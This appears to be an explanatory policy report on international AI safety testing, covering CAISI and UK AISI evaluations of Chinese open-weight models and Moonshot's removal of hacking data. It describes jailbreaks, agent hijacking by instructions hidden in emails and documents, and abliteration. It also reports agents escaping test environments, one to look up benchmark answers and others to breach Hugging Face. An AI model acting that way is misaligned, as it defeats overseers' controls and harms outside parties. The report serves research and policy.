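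Separate rule-makers can also try different policies and copy what works. So far there is little evidence of this in AI. Governments have written quite different laws, but the EU's rules for high-risk systems are delayed and California's law on frontier models is less than a year old. The clearest case of copying is the safety frameworks that other companies adopted after Anthropic's, though Anthropic may not have been the reason they did so.

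Cihon and colleagues proposed judging a fragmented system by whether its bodies contradict each other, whether they coordinate, and whether they fill gaps. By late 2026 there was some coordination, such as the merger of the Global Partnership's work with the OECD's. The open conflict between the American and Chinese groups was about supply chains and membership, and had little to do with safety rules. The bigger problem is that no international body can limit how fast anyone develops frontier models. Merging the existing bodies would not fill this gap, because none of them has that power.

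## What happens to safety testing and safeguards when systems are built apart?

Developers who build AI separately can still test it the same way if somebody keeps the tests comparable. The network of government testing institutes tries to do this, and has kept working as its members' governments have drifted apart. But it has no Chinese member, so much of what outsiders know about the safeguards on Chinese models comes from an American agency that is also supposed to promote American AI.

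### Three joint tests

The network started in November 2024 with a trial run. The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same evaluations on Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, and found that small differences in method could change the results.

The second exercise, in February 2025, examined whether two open-weight models followed safety rules outside English. GovInsider's *Singapore introduces three new AI governance initiatives* lists ten languages, including Mandarin, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu, and five categories of harm. The institutes had more than 6,000 prompts translated, and both people and an AI model graded the answers. The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm. The AI grader's reliability also varied, which is a problem because large evaluations usually depend on AI graders.

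The third exercise, whose results appeared in July 2025, tested AI agents. It covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025). The institutes mainly wanted to learn how to test agents, so the exercise did not produce a safety ranking.

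The United States is the only one of the network's ten members missing from the published lists of participants for the second and third exercises. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, shows its absence from the second. The United States has put more effort into the written guidance. It hosted the December 2025 meeting in San Diego, and NIST noted that the consensus there reflected much of its own testing center's work.

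Shared methods matter because a test score depends on how the test is run as well as on the model. American testers found that a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, scored 5 to 10 percent lower on mathematics problems without a prompt its developer had written for such problems. The network's July 2026 guidance therefore covers the settings evaluators use to run a model and the criteria they use to score its answers.

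That guidance came out around the network's latest meeting, in Seoul, and members plan to work on agents next. They have also published separate advice, including a Canadian paper summarized by AISI. It argues that evaluators should be open about their aims and methods but withhold dangerous details, such as data on biological weapons or successful ways around a model's safeguards. Such a rule would also let rivals compare testing methods without giving each other dangerous information.

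China and India are the most important countries missing from the network. In February 2025 several Chinese institutions formed the China AI Safety and Development Association, which presents itself abroad as a counterpart to the testing institutes but has not joined. No Chinese body is listed as a participant in the joint tests, even though two of the ten languages were Mandarin and Cantonese. The best-documented contact is between individual experts, for example at the 2025 Singapore conference on AI safety research.

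### American tests of Chinese models

The American member of the network is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate leading Chinese models, and CAISI has been publishing results since September 2025.

Its most detailed account of safeguards is CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Testers downloaded the model's weights and ran it on their own servers. They checked their setup by reproducing two of the scores reported by the model's developer, the Beijing company Z.ai. They then sent the model 30 openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, with and without a jailbreak (wording that gets a model to ignore its rules). They also tried to hijack agents built on the model by hiding instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents.

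| Published | Model | Capability compared with American models | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Best American model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks | With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of malicious requests, against 8% for American models |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Below GPT-5 and Opus 4 on cyber and software tasks | No results on misuse |
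| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months behind | No results on misuse |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Similar to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier | Refused most openly malicious cyber requests, but none of 10 tasks that involved writing exploits |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 (tested with the UK) | 32% on a test of writing exploits, against an average of 76% for the top American models | Did not stop the model from attempting attacks |

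CAISI has a stake in these results. When it published the first set, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI's mandate refers to "adversary" AI systems, and the agency chooses which shortcomings to look for. For example, it counted how often DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives but published no similar count for US government narratives.

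But its findings don't always suit the administration. In the first evaluation, one American model cost 35 percent less than DeepSeek's best at a similar level of performance. By May 2026, CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks. In 2025, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than the American ones to follow an attacker's hidden instructions. GLM-5.2 later resisted all 31 publicly known attacks of this kind, although testers' new attacks succeeded sooner against it than against American models.

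Chinese developers also have an incentive to report favorable results. DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks put V4 Pro about two months behind the best American models, while CAISI's put it eight months behind. CAISI's estimate is probably better, because CAISI committed to its tests in advance and some of them were not public, so developers could not have trained models on the answers to those.

The safeguard comparisons are harder to interpret. American companies train their models to refuse harmful requests and add external filters that check requests and answers. CAISI tested the American models with both protections but GLM-5.2 with only its training, because filters do not come with downloaded weights. The comparison is fair for an attacker who runs the model on their own hardware, but it could be unfair to Z.ai's own service, where CAISI warns that tests might give different results.

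The Kimi K3 evaluation is the strongest evidence, partly because a second government took part. K3's developer, Moonshot, released the model on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish the weights by July 27. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on July 23, so outsiders had an independent estimate of the danger before anyone could download the model. The testers asked K3 to write exploits for 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. K3 never reached the most serious outcome, running an attacker's own code, while the best American models did so for 20 flaws on average.

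In another test, K3 had to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, but it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Only four publicly released closed models had done that before. The simulated network had no defenders, and the test did not penalize actions that would have set off an alarm, so the result shows a danger mainly to small, badly protected systems.

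The testers had switched off the American models' outside filters to measure their full ability, which the public can't do. K3 might therefore be more useful to a criminal than a stronger American model that refuses to help. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the British institute puts open models four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten months in early 2025. The institute warned of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

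### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Three months later Moonshot removed security material from its models' training before the open release, a precaution few developers of open-weight models have taken. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company's models had become better at finding and exploiting software flaws as they received more training after the initial stage. Moonshot traced this to security material mixed into general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, where a model practices tasks and gets rewards for success. It removed both but kept the general programming tasks.

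Moonshot then measured the effect on its own test. The model gets the source code of a program, such as the Linux kernel, that has a recently disclosed flaw, along with a short hint and the finished program. It succeeds if it runs its own code on the target within three attempts. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that a version trained with the security material solved 90.5 percent of the tasks, the released version 81 percent, and the earlier K3 33.3 percent.

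Further training would have raised the score by 57 points, and removing the data reduced that gain by 9.5 points, about a sixth. The effect was probably so small because exploiting a program takes much the same skill as debugging one. A company that wants a model to program well may have to accept that it will also be fairly good at hacking.

Moonshot says open weights should not extend what hackers can do. It reports that K3.1 Pro remains weaker at hacking than closed models that have been public for at least three months, and argues that open access also helps defenders, such as teams checking old code. The test is Moonshot's own, so its comparison with closed models is weak evidence. The result for the removal itself is more believable, because Moonshot would presumably have reported a better number if it had wanted to mislead regulators.

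One company's restraint does little if a criminal can download another company's model. Moonshot reports that DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7 percent on the same test. An attacker with enough computing power could also recover some of K3.1 Pro's lost skill by training it on security material.

Still, Moonshot is not the only Chinese laboratory to act. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai delayed releasing the model's weights because of cybersecurity risk. Neither company is known to have acted on an order from a foreign government or an international body. Concern about hacking had spread through public evaluations, news of incidents and, in Moonshot's case, growing pressure from Washington.

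### Do national models come with safety tests?

Developers of national models publish safety results unevenly. The Swiss team behind Apertus tested its models for bias, toxic language and willingness to answer harmful requests. The report on Sherkala, the Kazakh-language model, describes the model's safety training and evaluation. K2 Think, from Abu Dhabi, came with scores for refusing dangerous requests and resisting jailbreaks. But within hours of its release in September 2025, the security company Adversa AI got around its safeguards. The model displayed its reasoning, including which rules had blocked a request, so the attackers could reword the request until the model answered it.

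Singapore's SEA-LION models are the weakest case of the four. In the documentation for several releases, the developers warn that they have not aligned the models for safety, and they leave that work to whoever uses them. The warning is honest, and a company with a safety team can do the work, but a small firm building a customer service chatbot may not read the warning.

These tests mostly measure whether a model gives offensive or harmful answers. Testing whether it can attack a network takes longer and costs more, and matters less for a model far behind the frontier. Developers of the strongest open-weight models don't have that excuse. Z.ai reported no results of its own for GLM-5.2 on cyberattacks, agent hijacking or safeguards, although CAISI thought it was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it was released.

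### How adaptation weakens safeguards

Training an open-weight model further on local data can undo the original developer's safety work even if nobody intends it. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo further on ten harmful examples for less than 20 cents, and it then complied with almost any harmful request. Training it instead on an ordinary, harmless set of instructions raised the share of harmful requests it complied with from about one in twenty to almost one in three.

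Anyone who has the weights can also remove the safeguards deliberately. One method, abliteration, finds and deletes the pattern in a model's internal activity that accompanies refusals, without further training. CAISI therefore calls its measurements of GLM-5.2 a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

Language is the other weak point. Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, translated harmful English requests into languages that are rare in training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. GPT-4 refused nearly all of the English versions, but an attacker who tried several of the rare languages got a usable answer 79 percent of the time. Both studies are from 2023 and newer models may resist better, but in 2025 the network's second joint test still found differences between languages.

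A model's behavior can differ by language in other ways. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26 percent of the Chinese government's talking points when asked in Chinese, 7 percent in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. A ministry that checks a model only in English could easily miss such a difference.

National programs that adapt a foreign model often face both problems, because its developers did little testing in the local language. They can reduce the risk by repeating the safety tests in that language after adapting the model, using the method from the network's joint exercise. Later improvements to the foreign model's safety training don't reach national models already built on it, much as security fixes to a program can fail to reach its forks.

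### What rivals still share

Test methods are the easiest to share between rival countries, because they are public and developers want comparable scores. Moonshot ran many of its tests of K3.1 Pro inside Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, a month after Anthropic had linked Moonshot to suspected distillation. The exploit test that the American and British institutes used on K3 comes from Carnegie Mellon University, and anyone in Beijing can run it too.

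Expert talks also continue, partly because they commit no government to anything. More than 100 experts attended the Singapore conference.

Reports of incidents spread less reliably. Constantin notes that K3 drew scrutiny in August 2026 after it escaped a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. A few weeks earlier, agents that OpenAI was evaluating had broken out of their test environment and breached Hugging Face, the American site where Chinese laboratories also publish their weights. Developers in China and the United States could learn from these cases because they became public. But no agreement between the two countries requires laboratories to report such incidents, so a company can keep an embarrassing one secret.

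Access to models is much more one-sided. Anyone can test a Chinese open-weight model, so CAISI needed no permission from Z.ai. Testing a closed American model at full strength requires the developer to switch off its filters, which the developers did for the American and British institutes. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House completed a voluntary framework for such tests of American models in August. No Chinese institute is known to have similar access. The West's access to Chinese models depends on Beijing continuing to let companies publish their weights.

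Binding limits are the hardest to agree on, as the history of nuclear testing shows. In 1958, scientists from the Soviet Union, the United States and several of their allies met in Geneva and agreed in less than two months on how a network of about 170 stations could detect nuclear explosions. Their governments then argued for five years about inspections. Small underground explosions were hard to tell from earthquakes without visiting the site, and the Soviet government regarded such visits as spying. The treaty they signed in 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from a distance. Underground testing remained legal and continued for decades.

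Any government can examine an open-weight model without anyone's consent, much as it could detect an atmospheric nuclear test. A training run inside a company's data center is harder for other governments to inspect, like an underground test. By this reasoning, the United States and China could more easily agree to test models for hacking skills before publishing their weights than to limit training, because each could check the other's published models. Such a rule would reduce misuse by criminals but would not address a dangerous model that a company kept private.
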